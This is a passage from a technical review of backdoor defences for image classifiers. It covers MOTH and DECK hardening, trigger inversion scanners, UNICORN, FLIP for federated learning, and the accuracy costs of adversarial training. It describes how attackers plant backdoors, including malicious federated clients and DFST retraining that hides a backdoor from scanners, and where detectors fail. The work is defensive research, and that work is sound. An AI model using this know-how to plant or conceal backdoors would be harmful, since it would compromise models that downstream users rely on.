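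1. Choose a pair of classes, a and b.
2. Search for the smallest trigger that turns a into b and the smallest that turns b into a.
3. Add each trigger to images of its victim class and keep the correct labels.
4. Update the network's weights on these images.
5. Record how much the two distances changed and return to step 1, unless clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

An image of a deer with the "horse" trigger keeps the label "deer", so the network learns to stop treating that trigger as evidence for a horse. The next search has to find a different trigger, usually a larger one.

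The search in step 2 handles both directions at once. Let p be 1 for an image of class a and 0 for an image of class b. Each direction has its own mask and pattern:

x′ = p · [(1 − m₀) · x + m₀ · Δ₀] + (1 − p) · [(1 − m₁) · x + m₁ · Δ₁]

The search minimises

classification loss towards the opposite class + λ · (‖m₀‖₁ + ‖m₁‖₁)

and checks the success rate of each direction separately. Whenever a trigger reaches the required rate and is smaller than the best so far, the algorithm saves it and adds a little random noise to the mask and pattern, which helps the search escape local minima.

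When Tao, Liu and colleagues trained on one direction at a time, the distances oscillated. Between iterations 250 and 400, for example, the distance from airplane to deer fell while the distance from deer to airplane kept growing. This happens when a flat boundary merely shifts towards one class. Training on the triggers for both directions together favours changes that lengthen both distances.

The benefit more likely comes from step 4 of the algorithm, where a single update uses both triggers, than from the joint search. Tao, Liu and colleagues credit the joint search because, they argue, the loss from both directions constrains each trigger. But in their published algorithm the two triggers share no variables or images, so for a fixed network, minimising the sum of the two losses should give the same triggers as two separate searches.

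Ten classes make 45 pairs and 43 classes make 903, so MOTH has a scheduler that chooses the pair with the largest expected gain. For a rough initial estimate, MOTH takes each target class, searches for one trigger that works on images from all the other classes, and records how far the loss falls for each of those classes. A large fall means the class started far from the target, which Tao, Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the distance has room to grow. Over roughly the first 1,000 iterations, the scheduler shifts from these estimates to measured growth, giving recent changes the most weight. It also picks a pair at random 30% of the time, so that a promising pair with a poor early result can still be chosen. To save time, each search starts from the pair's previous trigger, which typically still works on 40% to 60% of the new images.

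Tao, Liu and colleagues removed these components one at a time on a normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet20. The gain in the table is the average of the percentage increases in all 90 distances, so it differs slightly from the percentage increase in the average distance.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Minutes | Average distance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 91.52% | – | 53.49 | – |
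| Full MOTH | 90.34% | 30 | 109.70 | 108.62% |
| One direction at a time | 90.69% | 35 | 94.16 | 78.90% |
| No reuse of earlier triggers | 90.65% | 45 | 103.45 | 95.59% |
| Separate first search for every pair | 90.44% | 52 | 105.28 | 99.53% |
| No scheduler | 88.78% | 120 | 111.09 | 112.84% |

Two-sided training has the largest effect on distance, and the scheduler has the largest effect on speed. The one-sided version also lost slightly less accuracy, so its smaller gain may partly reflect milder training. The differences among the other versions are too small to interpret from a single network.

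### Further growth after adversarial training

The table below compares adversarial training alone, adversarial training followed by MOTH, and MOTH applied to a normally trained network. Each cell gives the average class distance, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, then MOTH | MOTH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 209.59 (74.9%) | 270.57 (74.0%) | 109.70 (90.3%) |
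| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 189.49 (73.9%) | 276.93 (73.5%) | 121.64 (86.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 201.07 (76.0%) | 326.85 (75.1%) | 92.93 (91.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 195.90 (78.5%) | 297.40 (77.6%) | 113.46 (91.3%) |
| SVHN, Network in Network | 90.10 (91.6%) | 136.96 (91.4%) | 131.39 (95.0%) |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 78.27 (92.9%) | 137.68 (92.5%) | 160.65 (94.5%) |
| GTSRB, Network in Network | 88.51 (91.0%) | 142.10 (90.3%) | 117.30 (95.6%) |
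| LISA, small convolutional network | 213.70 (75.4%) | 278.11 (74.7%) | 178.31 (96.3%) |
| LISA, ResNet20 | 215.07 (80.5%) | 283.53 (81.3%) | 177.41 (98.3%) |

Across the five networks in Tao, Liu and colleagues' main comparison, which leaves out LISA, GTSRB and the ResNet50, the average distance after adversarial training was 153.70, and MOTH raised it to 229.80. The average gain per pair was 53.18%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.58 percentage points, and robust accuracy did not fall on average. Adversarial training had therefore left the distance well below what the networks could reach without becoming noticeably less accurate.

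The SVHN results are even clearer evidence that the classes did not set the limit. MOTH alone gave the ResNet32 twice the average distance that adversarial training did, 160.65 against 78.27, and left it more accurate. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave the ResNet20 the larger distance, 209.59 against 109.70 for MOTH alone. But the adversarially trained network was about 15 percentage points less accurate, while MOTH stops after a small loss of accuracy. A fair comparison would need networks of equal accuracy, which Tao, Liu and colleagues did not train.

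The gains were larger still on 30 clean networks from the fourth round of TrojAI. NIST had already trained these networks adversarially, and MOTH increased their distances by 232.39% on average. They classify synthetic road signs, span 16 architectures, and are larger than most of the networks in the table.

On ImageNet, MOTH increased the sizes of three triggers in an adversarially trained network from 1,091–1,598 to 1,981–2,368. Their order by size now matched human intuitions about which animals look alike, and one trigger showed a bird's whole body instead of only its beak. But even the largest was equivalent to a square of only about 28 × 28 pixels, or 1.6% of the picture.

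Across the nine combinations in the table, the average gain is 119.87% for normally trained networks and 52.87% for adversarially trained ones. The paper's abstract gives a higher average, 177.63%, for a broader collection of networks.

### Training on shared patterns and on every pair

Training on shared perturbations takes less computation than ordinary adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues' *Universal Adversarial Training* keeps one faint pattern throughout training and adds it to every image. After each weight update, the method takes one gradient step to make the pattern more harmful, then clips it to the perturbation limit. Because it doesn't search for a separate perturbation for each image, training takes only about twice as long as normal training.

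The method does well at its intended task. On CIFAR-10, a universally trained network kept 91.8% accuracy under the worst shared pattern within 8/255, compared with 86.1% for a PGD-trained network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 93.5% against 87.25%. Mummadi and colleagues likewise found that ordinary adversarial training gives up more accuracy than protection against shared perturbations requires.

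But resisting faint shared patterns did not give networks long class distances. When Tao, Liu and colleagues used universal adversarial training on their nine networks, the average distance fell in four of them. They also compared two kinds of training on inverted triggers. One used triggers that send all other classes into a target class, and the other covered every pair of classes for 100 iterations each. The table gives averages over the nine networks.

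| Method | Gain, normally trained | Minutes | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Gain, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training | 24% | 146 | 1.4 | not tested |
| Triggers from all classes into one | 61% | 63 | 0.7 | 33% |
| Every pair in turn | 124% | 439 | 1.1 | 51% |
| MOTH | 120% | 57 | 0.8 | 53% |

The times and accuracy losses are for the normally trained networks. Universal adversarial training starts from scratch, while the other three methods start from a network that is already trained.

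*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) makes the training perturbations more like triggers by giving each true class its own pattern. The paper notes that such patterns are impractical for an attack because the attacker would need to know each image's true class, although someone putting a sticker on a stop sign does know it. Like the single shared pattern, these patterns have no fixed target, so training on them may not help much against triggers that have one.

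Training on every pair of classes gives about the same distances as MOTH but takes far longer when there are many classes. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, it took 1,684 minutes, compared with 74 for MOTH. Training on every pair did reach a higher average distance there, 167.42 compared with 117.30, and slightly higher accuracy. On the SVHN ResNet32, MOTH reached 160.65 and the slower method 126.60.

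### When nobody holds images of every class

Two-sided training needs images of both classes, which may be unavailable in federated learning. There, many participants (clients) train copies of a shared network on their own private data, and a server combines the results. A malicious client can plant a backdoor through its contribution. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) adapted MOTH so that honest clients could counteract this.

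Each honest client estimates the class distances on its own data, stores them and hardens the most promising pairs. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it trains in both directions. Otherwise it trains only in the direction for which it has images. The combined network tends to be less confident about triggered images after this training, so FLIP also rejects any input whose prediction confidence falls below a threshold.

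In the harder of two tests, four of the ten clients in every round were malicious. FLIP reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 84.73% to 22.90%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.83% to 71.28%. On MNIST, attack success fell from 100% to 1.93%. Most of the nine rival defences failed in this test, though Krum did better than FLIP on MNIST. In the easier test, where each attacker took part in only one round, several rivals beat FLIP on CIFAR-10.

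Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier with one honest and one malicious client, hardening can't lower the attacker's loss if the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one in every pixel value. That condition is hard to meet, because trigger inversion often finds a smaller trigger in a different part of the image. In their main results, they report attack success but not class distance, so the results don't show how much class distance a client loses by training in only one direction.

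### Limits set by the classes themselves

MOTH lengthens some class distances more than others. During training on the CIFAR-10 ResNet20, the distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 iterations and then stopped growing, while the distance between deer and horse barely changed. Tao, Liu and colleagues conclude that the bird-to-horse distance had reached its maximum, and that deer and horse are too similar to move much further apart.

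In repeated measurements on a normally trained ResNet20, the distance was 50 from deer to horse and 52 from bird to horse, so the starting distances don't explain why the two pairs responded so differently. This favours the explanation that similarity limits growth. But a plateau during training may also mean that this training method has stopped making progress. The starting value of 37 suggests that readings during training run lower than full measurements, so 61 isn't a reliable maximum either.

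*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach to detecting backdoors in the TrojAI competitions, despite its false alarms. Tao, Liu and colleagues hardened the 32 clean networks that the best contestant's scanner had wrongly flagged as backdoored in the fourth round. The scanner then flagged only six of them. Hardening lowered the networks' clean accuracy by an average of 0.13%.

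The scanner still caught every poisoned network it had caught before, as expected, because Tao, Liu and colleagues hardened only the clean ones. A real user wouldn't know which networks were clean, and hardening them all before the scan would weaken the planted backdoors that the scanner is supposed to find. Tao, Liu and colleagues propose instead that developers harden their networks before release and publish the class distances. A backdoor planted later would make the distance between the affected classes conspicuously short. Publishing the distances would help only users who trust them.

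Similar classes account for at least some of the six remaining false alarms. In one network, two road signs differed only in an arrow at the centre. MOTH increased the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964, equivalent to a square of about 36 × 36 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. An injected trigger in the same competition had a size of 4,215, so any size limit low enough to clear this clean network would also have cleared the network with that trigger. More training could not keep increasing the distance between such signs indefinitely, because a patch that repaints the arrow turns one sign into the other.

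*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) points out that a class that is easy to tell apart from all the others can also raise false alarms, because it may naturally give the extreme readings that detectors look for. The paper's method adjusts the detector and leaves the network unchanged.

Scanners can also fail in the other direction when classes are similar. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses trigger inversion to look for backdoors in adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its failures occurred on datasets with fine-grained classes that the model had trouble separating.

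### Has any network reached the maximum?

Tao, Liu and colleagues' networks show that adversarial training does not reach the maximum trigger size, but their own method, MOTH, probably does not either. Training on every pair of classes produced longer distances than MOTH on several networks, including GTSRB. MOTH's results also depend on the starting network. On the SVHN ResNet32, it reached 160.65 from a normally trained network but only 137.68 from an adversarially trained one. MOTH stops at a preset loss of accuracy, so its final distances also partly reflect how much loss the user will accept.

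The maximum is also hard to measure. Training may not find the best classifier, which makes the estimate too low, and trigger inversion may not find the smallest trigger, which makes it too high. A measured distance is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the maximum.

The second error is a particular concern for MOTH because the search used to measure its results closely resembles the one it trains against. A network might learn to resist the triggers this search tends to find but remain vulnerable to others of the same size. ABS also found larger triggers after hardening, which is evidence against this, but it was run on only one network hardened with MOTH.

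Later work offers some support. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used MOTH with a newer search for patch triggers. On a CIFAR-10 network, hardening reduced the success rate of natural patch triggers within a fixed size limit from 94.99% to 26.93%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. This doesn't settle the matter, because the same kind of search again produced both the training triggers and the test triggers. A stricter test would be to harden a network with one search and attack it with several others.

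Tao, Cheng and colleagues also come closest to measuring how trigger size changes with the adversarial training budget. They tested five ImageNet ResNet50 networks trained with different L2 budgets. At the smaller budgets, patches no larger than a typical injected trigger still succeeded more than 70% of the time. At a budget of 5, a working patch had to be much larger than a typical injected trigger, but the network's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, against 75.80% after normal training. At least on ImageNet, the size needed for a working trigger evidently hadn't levelled off before that budget.

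We can derive a firm upper limit on trigger size without any search, but it is far too high to be useful. If a trigger replaces the whole picture with a horse that the network classifies correctly, the network will answer "horse" whatever the original picture showed. On CIFAR-10, that trigger has a size of 3,072, counting all three colour channels. The longest average distance that Tao, Liu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 was 359.57, from training on every pair after adversarial training. The true maximum for a given pair could lie almost anywhere between figures like these. Researchers could narrow the range by pasting larger and larger pieces of a horse over pictures of birds and recording when people start to call the result a horse.

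## Whether protection carries over from one kind of trigger to another

MOTH increases distances for patch triggers, and its measure reflects how much of a picture a trigger overwrites. Colour filters, warps and blends change almost every pixel, so a large patch distance may not protect against them. To test this, Tao, Liu and colleagues built a second method, *DECK*, with its own measure of distance. By that measure, adversarial training again gives only partial protection, but MOTH makes some networks easier to attack.

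### Why pixel counts fail for filters and warps

A colour filter changes nearly all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture whether its effect is faint or garish, so counting changed pixels can't distinguish the two. Adding up the sizes of the changes works little better. Brightening every colour value by 10 steps out of 255 has an L1 size of about 120, the same as turning a block of 40 pixels from black to white, yet the block would be obvious and many people would miss the brightening. Warps are harder still because they move pixels, so the change in each value depends on the edges in that picture, and no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it.

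Researchers who design attacks face the same problem. *BadPatches* (2025), an attack on image classifiers, limits how many pixels its square trigger may cover but sets no such limit for its blend and warp triggers. *GhostSplat* (2026), an attack on networks that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs, finds that a conspicuous checkerboard can count as a small change under PSNR, a score based on the average squared pixel error. The paper relies mainly on LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the features a trained network extracts from them.

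### How DECK searches for a whole-image trigger

DECK also compares features. An encoder turns a picture into features, which are grids of numbers that respond to things like colours, edges and textures, and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Tao, Liu and colleagues took the encoder from a network already trained on ImageNet, trained a decoder for it once, and used the pair on every network they examined. DECK runs its search for a given victim class and target class.

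1. Rescale each colour channel so that every picture has the same mean and standard deviation.
2. Pass the picture through the encoder.
3. Alter the features with a transformation layer, which divides them into regions and applies a separate set of small filters to each.
4. Decode the altered features into a picture.
5. Show that picture to the network under examination and compute the loss.
6. Adjust the transformation layer and the shared mean and standard deviation to reduce the loss, then repeat.

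The encoder, the decoder and the examined network stay fixed during the search. Every picture goes through the same transformation, but the pixel changes differ because each depends on the surrounding values. The separate regions let DECK imitate triggers such as the Toaster photo filter, which turns the centre of a picture dark orange and lightens the area around it.

The loss is

L = L_class + α · (0.001 · L_content + 100 · L_SSIM + 0.05 · L_smooth + L_norm)

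- L_class falls as more pictures go to the target class.
- L_content is the mean squared difference between the encoder's features for the original picture and for the triggered one.
- L_SSIM is meant to preserve structural similarity, a standard score of how well two pictures match in their local structure. The paper writes this term as the score itself, which is highest for identical pictures, so the code presumably minimises its negative.
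- L_smooth discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
- L_norm keeps the shared mean and standard deviation close to those of ordinary pictures.

The weight α changes during the search to balance misclassification against picture quality. The structural term in the loss has the largest effect. When Tao, Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet20 on DECK's triggers, the model's distances grew by 52.66% with the full loss and by 27.91% without that term.

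L_content is also the measure of distance. As with MOTH, the trigger has to flip 90% of 100 validation images, and the distance used is the smallest from three runs. Because the measure is squared, a 33% increase is only about a 15% increase before squaring. The decoder probably also adds to each distance, since it can't restore a picture perfectly even when the transformation changes nothing.

### What adversarial training does to whole-image distances

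In one normally trained ImageNet network, DECK found a shift in colour tone that made the network classify 96% of fish pictures as a bird. The new tones resembled those in photographs of that bird, which suggests that the network relied partly on colour to recognise it.

The table gives average whole-image distances for five networks whose patch distances Tao, Liu and colleagues had already measured.

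| Dataset and network | Normal training | Adversarial training | Normal, then DECK | Adversarial, then DECK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 22.62 | 32.28 | 34.60 | 39.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 21.18 | 30.28 | 25.95 | 41.29 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 27.60 | 34.50 | 37.88 | 43.31 |
| SVHN, Network in Network | 23.43 | 45.99 | 37.55 | 67.60 |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 36.40 | 47.54 | 87.20 | 56.54 |

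Adversarial training increased the distance in all five networks and in four others. The whole-image gains follow a different pattern from the patch gains. Patch distances at least tripled on CIFAR-10 and grew by about 40% on SVHN, but the largest whole-image gain in this table is on SVHN, where the Network in Network's distance nearly doubled.

Further training with DECK raised the distances of the five adversarially trained networks by another 33.34% on average and lowered their accuracy by 0.30 percentage points. In the other four networks, the average gain was 16.63%. Adversarial training therefore does not raise the distances as far as possible for whole-image triggers either.

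DECK also gave three of the normally trained networks in the table longer distances than their adversarially trained counterparts: the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 and VGG19, and the SVHN ResNet32. Their clean accuracy averaged 91.68%, compared with 81.27% for the adversarially trained versions. A CIFAR-10 ResNet50 gave the same result, but the traffic-sign networks did not. On LISA, where the adversarial training budget was 0.1, the ResNet20's distance was 92.81 with adversarial training and 34.71 with DECK. Adversarial training lowered that network's accuracy by 18 percentage points, so neither method was better on both distance and accuracy.

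### When a longer patch distance comes with a shorter whole-image distance

The measures disagree most on the SVHN ResNet32, where MOTH produced its largest gain in patch distance and, among the normally trained networks, its largest loss in whole-image distance. As a check, Tao, Liu and colleagues measured distances with a separate search limited to colour filters.

| SVHN ResNet32 | Patch distance | Whole-image distance, DECK search | Whole-image distance, filter search |
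|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 55.11 | 36.40 | 23.30 |
| After MOTH | 160.65 | 27.48 | 11.20 |
| Average change per pair of classes | +190.40% | −23.90% | −69.47% |

The filter search found an even larger drop, so a quirk of DECK's search is unlikely to explain the result. MOTH also reduced whole-image distance by 14% and 17% in two adversarially trained SVHN networks. But it raised that distance by 14% in the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 and by 34% on average in ten clean networks from TrojAI.

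Tao, Liu and colleagues suggest that on SVHN, Neural Cleanse tends to find triggers of only a few pixels, so MOTH trains on little that resembles a filter. That would explain why protection against filters didn't improve, but not why it got worse. It may have worsened because the network learned to rely less on small local details and more on broad cues such as overall colour and contrast, which a filter can easily change.

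A linear classifier shows how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose the classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, and that the sum must change by g to cross the boundary. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the smallest changes that achieve this are

smallest L1 change = g / max |wᵢ|

smallest L-infinity change = g / Σ |wᵢ|

Spreading the weight over many values lowers the largest weight, which makes the smallest L1 change bigger. It can also raise the sum of the weights relative to g, which makes the smallest L-infinity change smaller. In the earlier invented example, the classifier that averages 100 values is ten times safer than the single-value classifier when measured by total change, but ten times less safe when measured by the largest change to any one value. Squaring also makes DECK's measure give little weight to faint changes spread over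 many features, although the measure isn't the L-infinity norm.

The maximal class distance for a pair of classes therefore depends on how distance is measured and which kinds of trigger the search allows. The classifier that reaches the maximum for patches may do badly against filters. *DECK* describes a boundary perpendicular to the line between the class centres as provably optimal, but even for a linear classifier this holds only for straight-line distance. Under other norms, a different boundary can be optimal.

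The two goals are sometimes compatible. DECK raised the patch distance of the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 from 53.49 to 64.29, though MOTH raised it to 109.70. *DECK* calls the methods complementary but reports no network trained with both, which would be the natural next test. An attacker can choose whichever trigger is least noticeable, so a network's protection depends on the shortest distance across all kinds of trigger. Finding that distance requires a common unit. Researchers could at least put both kinds of trigger on one scale by computing DECK's feature difference for pictures with a patch as well.

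### MOTH against planted triggers it was not built for

The results look better when the trigger is planted and the aim is to remove it. Tao, Liu and colleagues tested MOTH on two kinds of planted trigger it was not designed for. Reflection triggers overlay a second image that looks like a reflection in glass. Composite triggers combine objects from two classes, so that the model might label an image of a car and an airplane as "cat". The table compares MOTH with neural attention distillation by attack success rate.

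| Planted trigger | Before repair | After distillation | After MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, GTSRB | 83.33% | 20.83% | 0.00% |
| Reflection, three CIFAR-10 networks | 95.78–99.10% | 75.17–97.16% | 8.92–15.33% |
| Composite, MNIST | 99.51% | 97.10% | 17.60% |
| Composite, Fashion-MNIST | 97.20% | 92.10% | 38.00% |
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 87.60% | 46.80% | 44.50% |
| Composite, SVHN | 89.24% | 66.15% | 37.00% |

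Composite triggers probably survive better because they consist of features the network needs. The network can learn to ignore a stray patch, but not airplanes and cars if it has to classify them.

For filter triggers, Tao, Liu and colleagues used 28 poisoned TrojAI networks. MOTH reduced attack success to below 3.1% in 23 of them and left a substantial part of the backdoor in the other five. They then changed the measure. In place of a mask and a pattern, the search looked for the smallest shift in each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ that produced the target class:

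x′ = (x − μₓ) / σₓ · σ + μ

Here μₓ and σₓ are the picture's own mean and standard deviation. With this version, attack success fell to nearly zero in 27 networks and to about 10% in the remaining one. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so the gain came from searching for the right kind of trigger. The formula later became the first step of DECK.

*DECK* repeats the comparison on 34 filter-poisoned TrojAI networks. MOTH repaired 28 of them and DECK repaired all 34. On 16 networks with other triggers, mostly whole-image ones, average attack success fell from 97.16% to 31.68% with MOTH and 4.90% with DECK. MOTH worked well against blends and warps, reducing attack success to at most 12.26%. It worked poorly against DFST, in which the attacker gives pictures a sunrise style and retrains the network to hide the backdoor from scanners. In one DFST network, the attack still succeeded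 86.56% of the time after MOTH and 12.33% after DECK.

These successes are weak evidence about natural backdoors. MOTH reduced the success rate of a planted blend backdoor on SVHN from 92.37% to 0.20%, even though it can shorten natural whole-image distances on that dataset. Ordinary further training on clean pictures reduced the same backdoor's success rate to 0.54%, so that backdoor was easy to remove.

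### Searching several kinds of trigger at once

DECK covers many whole-image triggers but leaves patches to MOTH. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, try to cover both with one formula:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t )

This formula adds a function φ to the Neural Cleanse trigger. φ converts the picture into another representation, the mask m and pattern t are applied there, and the inverse φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula describes an ordinary patch or blend. With other choices of φ, changing a small part of the new representation can produce a filter or a warp in the picture.

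UNICORN does not require φ to be specified in advance. It trains two neural networks, one for φ and one for its inverse, together with the mask and pattern. The search maximises attack success under four constraints.

- Converting a picture and converting it back must nearly restore the original.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The triggered picture must have a structural similarity of at least 0.85 to the original.
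- Inside the examined network, a small part of the activations must be enough to produce the target class, whatever the rest of the picture contains.

Wang, Mei and colleagues include the last constraint because planted backdoors behave this way. On one type of network, removing the constraint lowered the average success of the recovered triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%.

They compared UNICORN with older searches on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18. The table gives the success rates of the recovered triggers on new pictures.

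| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blend | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| Kelvin photo filter | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| WaNet warp | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 55.83% | 99.33% |

In a detection test on 20 clean networks and 20 poisoned with filter triggers, UNICORN classified 97.5% correctly, while Neural Cleanse classified 52.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. Both scored 95% on triggers such as patches and blends.

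But UNICORN doesn't supply the missing common measure. It learns a new φ in every search, so a mask covering 5% of one representation isn't comparable with a mask covering 5% of another. It also maximises success within fixed limits, which shows whether a trigger exists within those limits but not how small a trigger could be. The last constraint steers the search towards planted backdoors, so the search may miss natural ones.

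Tao, Wang and colleagues sorted backdoor attacks on image models into four classes, by what the trigger alters and how the change is measured, and built a separate detector for natural backdoors in each class. Across 56 models, these detectors found 315 natural backdoors, while existing scanners found at most 65. A model that passes a scan for one kind of trigger may therefore still contain many backdoors of other kinds.

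More recent papers also cover several kinds of trigger but don't compare their sizes on a common scale. *InverTune* (2025) reports that its trigger search for CLIP can recover whole-image transformations as well as patches. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests one repair method on a black patch, a noisy patch, patches in all four corners and a blended trigger. Attack success fell from over 90% to nearly zero in each case. All of these triggers were planted, so the result doesn't show whether natural triggers became larger.

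*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses attack success rate as the measure for every type of trigger. It defines a separate search space for each type, including patches, blends, filters and warps, and searches each for the trigger with the highest success rate. The search uses only the model's outputs, so it proceeds by trial and error. It makes a random change to the trigger, keeps the change if the success rate rises, and early on sometimes keeps a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. Because one small change to the trigger rarely changes how the model classifies an image, the search tracks a smoothed success rate, which correlates almost perfectly with the real one.

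Popovic and colleagues count any highly successful trigger as a vulnerability, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. But success rates are comparable across trigger types only if the search spaces allow equally noticeable changes. A patch of unlimited size, for example, can succeed by covering the whole picture. Someone still has to decide how strong a filter must be to be as noticeable as a patch of a given size. One way is to use a perceptual score such as LPIPS, checked against human judgments.

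## What the protection costs in accuracy and in robustness to other attacks

Adversarial training increases the minimum trigger size in most networks, but the networks then misclassify ordinary pictures more often and take several times as long to train. Tao, Liu and colleagues trained small networks that lost between 2 and 22 percentage points of clean accuracy. Current robust models usually lose less, though still several points. Adversarially trained networks resist the changes used in training, but only part of that resistance carries over to triggers and other kinds of change.

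### Accuracy in small networks

The last column below gives the loss when Tao, Liu and colleagues applied MOTH, their class-distance hardening, to the normally trained network instead.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Points lost | Points lost with MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 91.52% | 74.87% | 16.65 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 88.09% | 73.94% | 14.15 | 1.28 |
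| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 92.30% | 76.00% | 16.30 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 92.71% | 78.45% | 14.26 | 1.46 |
| SVHN, Network in Network | 95.61% | 91.63% | 3.98 | 0.62 |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 95.15% | 92.94% | 2.21 | 0.66 |
| GTSRB, Network in Network | 95.28% | 90.96% | 4.32 | none |
| LISA, small convolutional network | 97.30% | 75.43% | 21.87 | 0.99 |
| LISA, ResNet20 | 98.86% | 80.54% | 18.32 | 0.57 |

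Adversarial training reduced accuracy by 12.5 points on average, and MOTH reduced it by less than one. The comparison favours MOTH because MOTH stops after a preset loss of accuracy, but on SVHN it also produced larger class distances than adversarial training did.

The accuracy loss depends heavily on the data. CIFAR-10 networks lost about five times as much as SVHN networks at almost the same budget, probably because digits are easier to tell apart than animals. The LISA networks were trained with the largest budget, 0.1, and on only 5,635 images. Weng and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 17 points, which is within the range of these results, and Gao and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as the budget rose.

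### Current robust models

These are small networks from 2022, and robust models have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of robust and normally trained models with the same or a similar architecture. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean points lost |
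|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity of 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one. Among exact matches, the mean accuracy loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were trained on extra data, which makes the loss look smaller than it is if their normally trained counterparts were not.

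The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best normally trained model. On ImageNet, the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 78.80%, compared with 91.0%. The robust models' accuracy under attack is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is half as large.

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a model with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That model is more accurate on unaltered pictures than any of the normally trained CIFAR-10 networks in Tao, Liu and colleagues' experiments.

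Robust accuracy may not rise much further. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data. Extrapolating from the trend, they predict that robust accuracy will plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

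None of these benchmark scores measures trigger size, and results from older networks may not apply to newer ones. Tao, Cheng and colleagues needed unusually large patches on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, but that network was far less accurate than today's best robust model.

### Why robust training lowers accuracy

The usual explanation is that adversarial training makes a network give up features that are useful but easy to reverse. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model of this, adapted from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature with mean y and d weak features with mean ηy, where η is small. All features have independent noise with standard deviation σ.

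The most accurate classifier adds up all the features, giving each weak one a weight of η. Its clean accuracy, and that of a classifier that uses only the strong feature, are

all features: Φ( √(1 + dη²) / σ )

strong feature only: Φ( 1 / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The figures below are for 300 weak features, η = 0.1 and σ = 1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy if an attacker can shift every feature by 0.2 |
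|---|---|---|
| All features | 97.7% | 13.6% |
| Strong feature only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Each weak feature carries little information, but 300 together carry a lot. A shift of 0.2 moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, so it favours the wrong class. Adversarial training against shifts of up to 0.2 therefore gives the weak features no weight and loses the accuracy they provided. More data or a better training method would not avoid the loss in this model.

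On real pictures, part of the loss comes from a shortage of data. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained the same type of network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures from an image generator. With only real pictures, the network reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a PGD attack. With 90% generated pictures, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Both accuracies rose, so improving one does not always require lowering the other. The gain may be smaller for other architectures, since they used a vision transformer, which overfits easily on small datasets.

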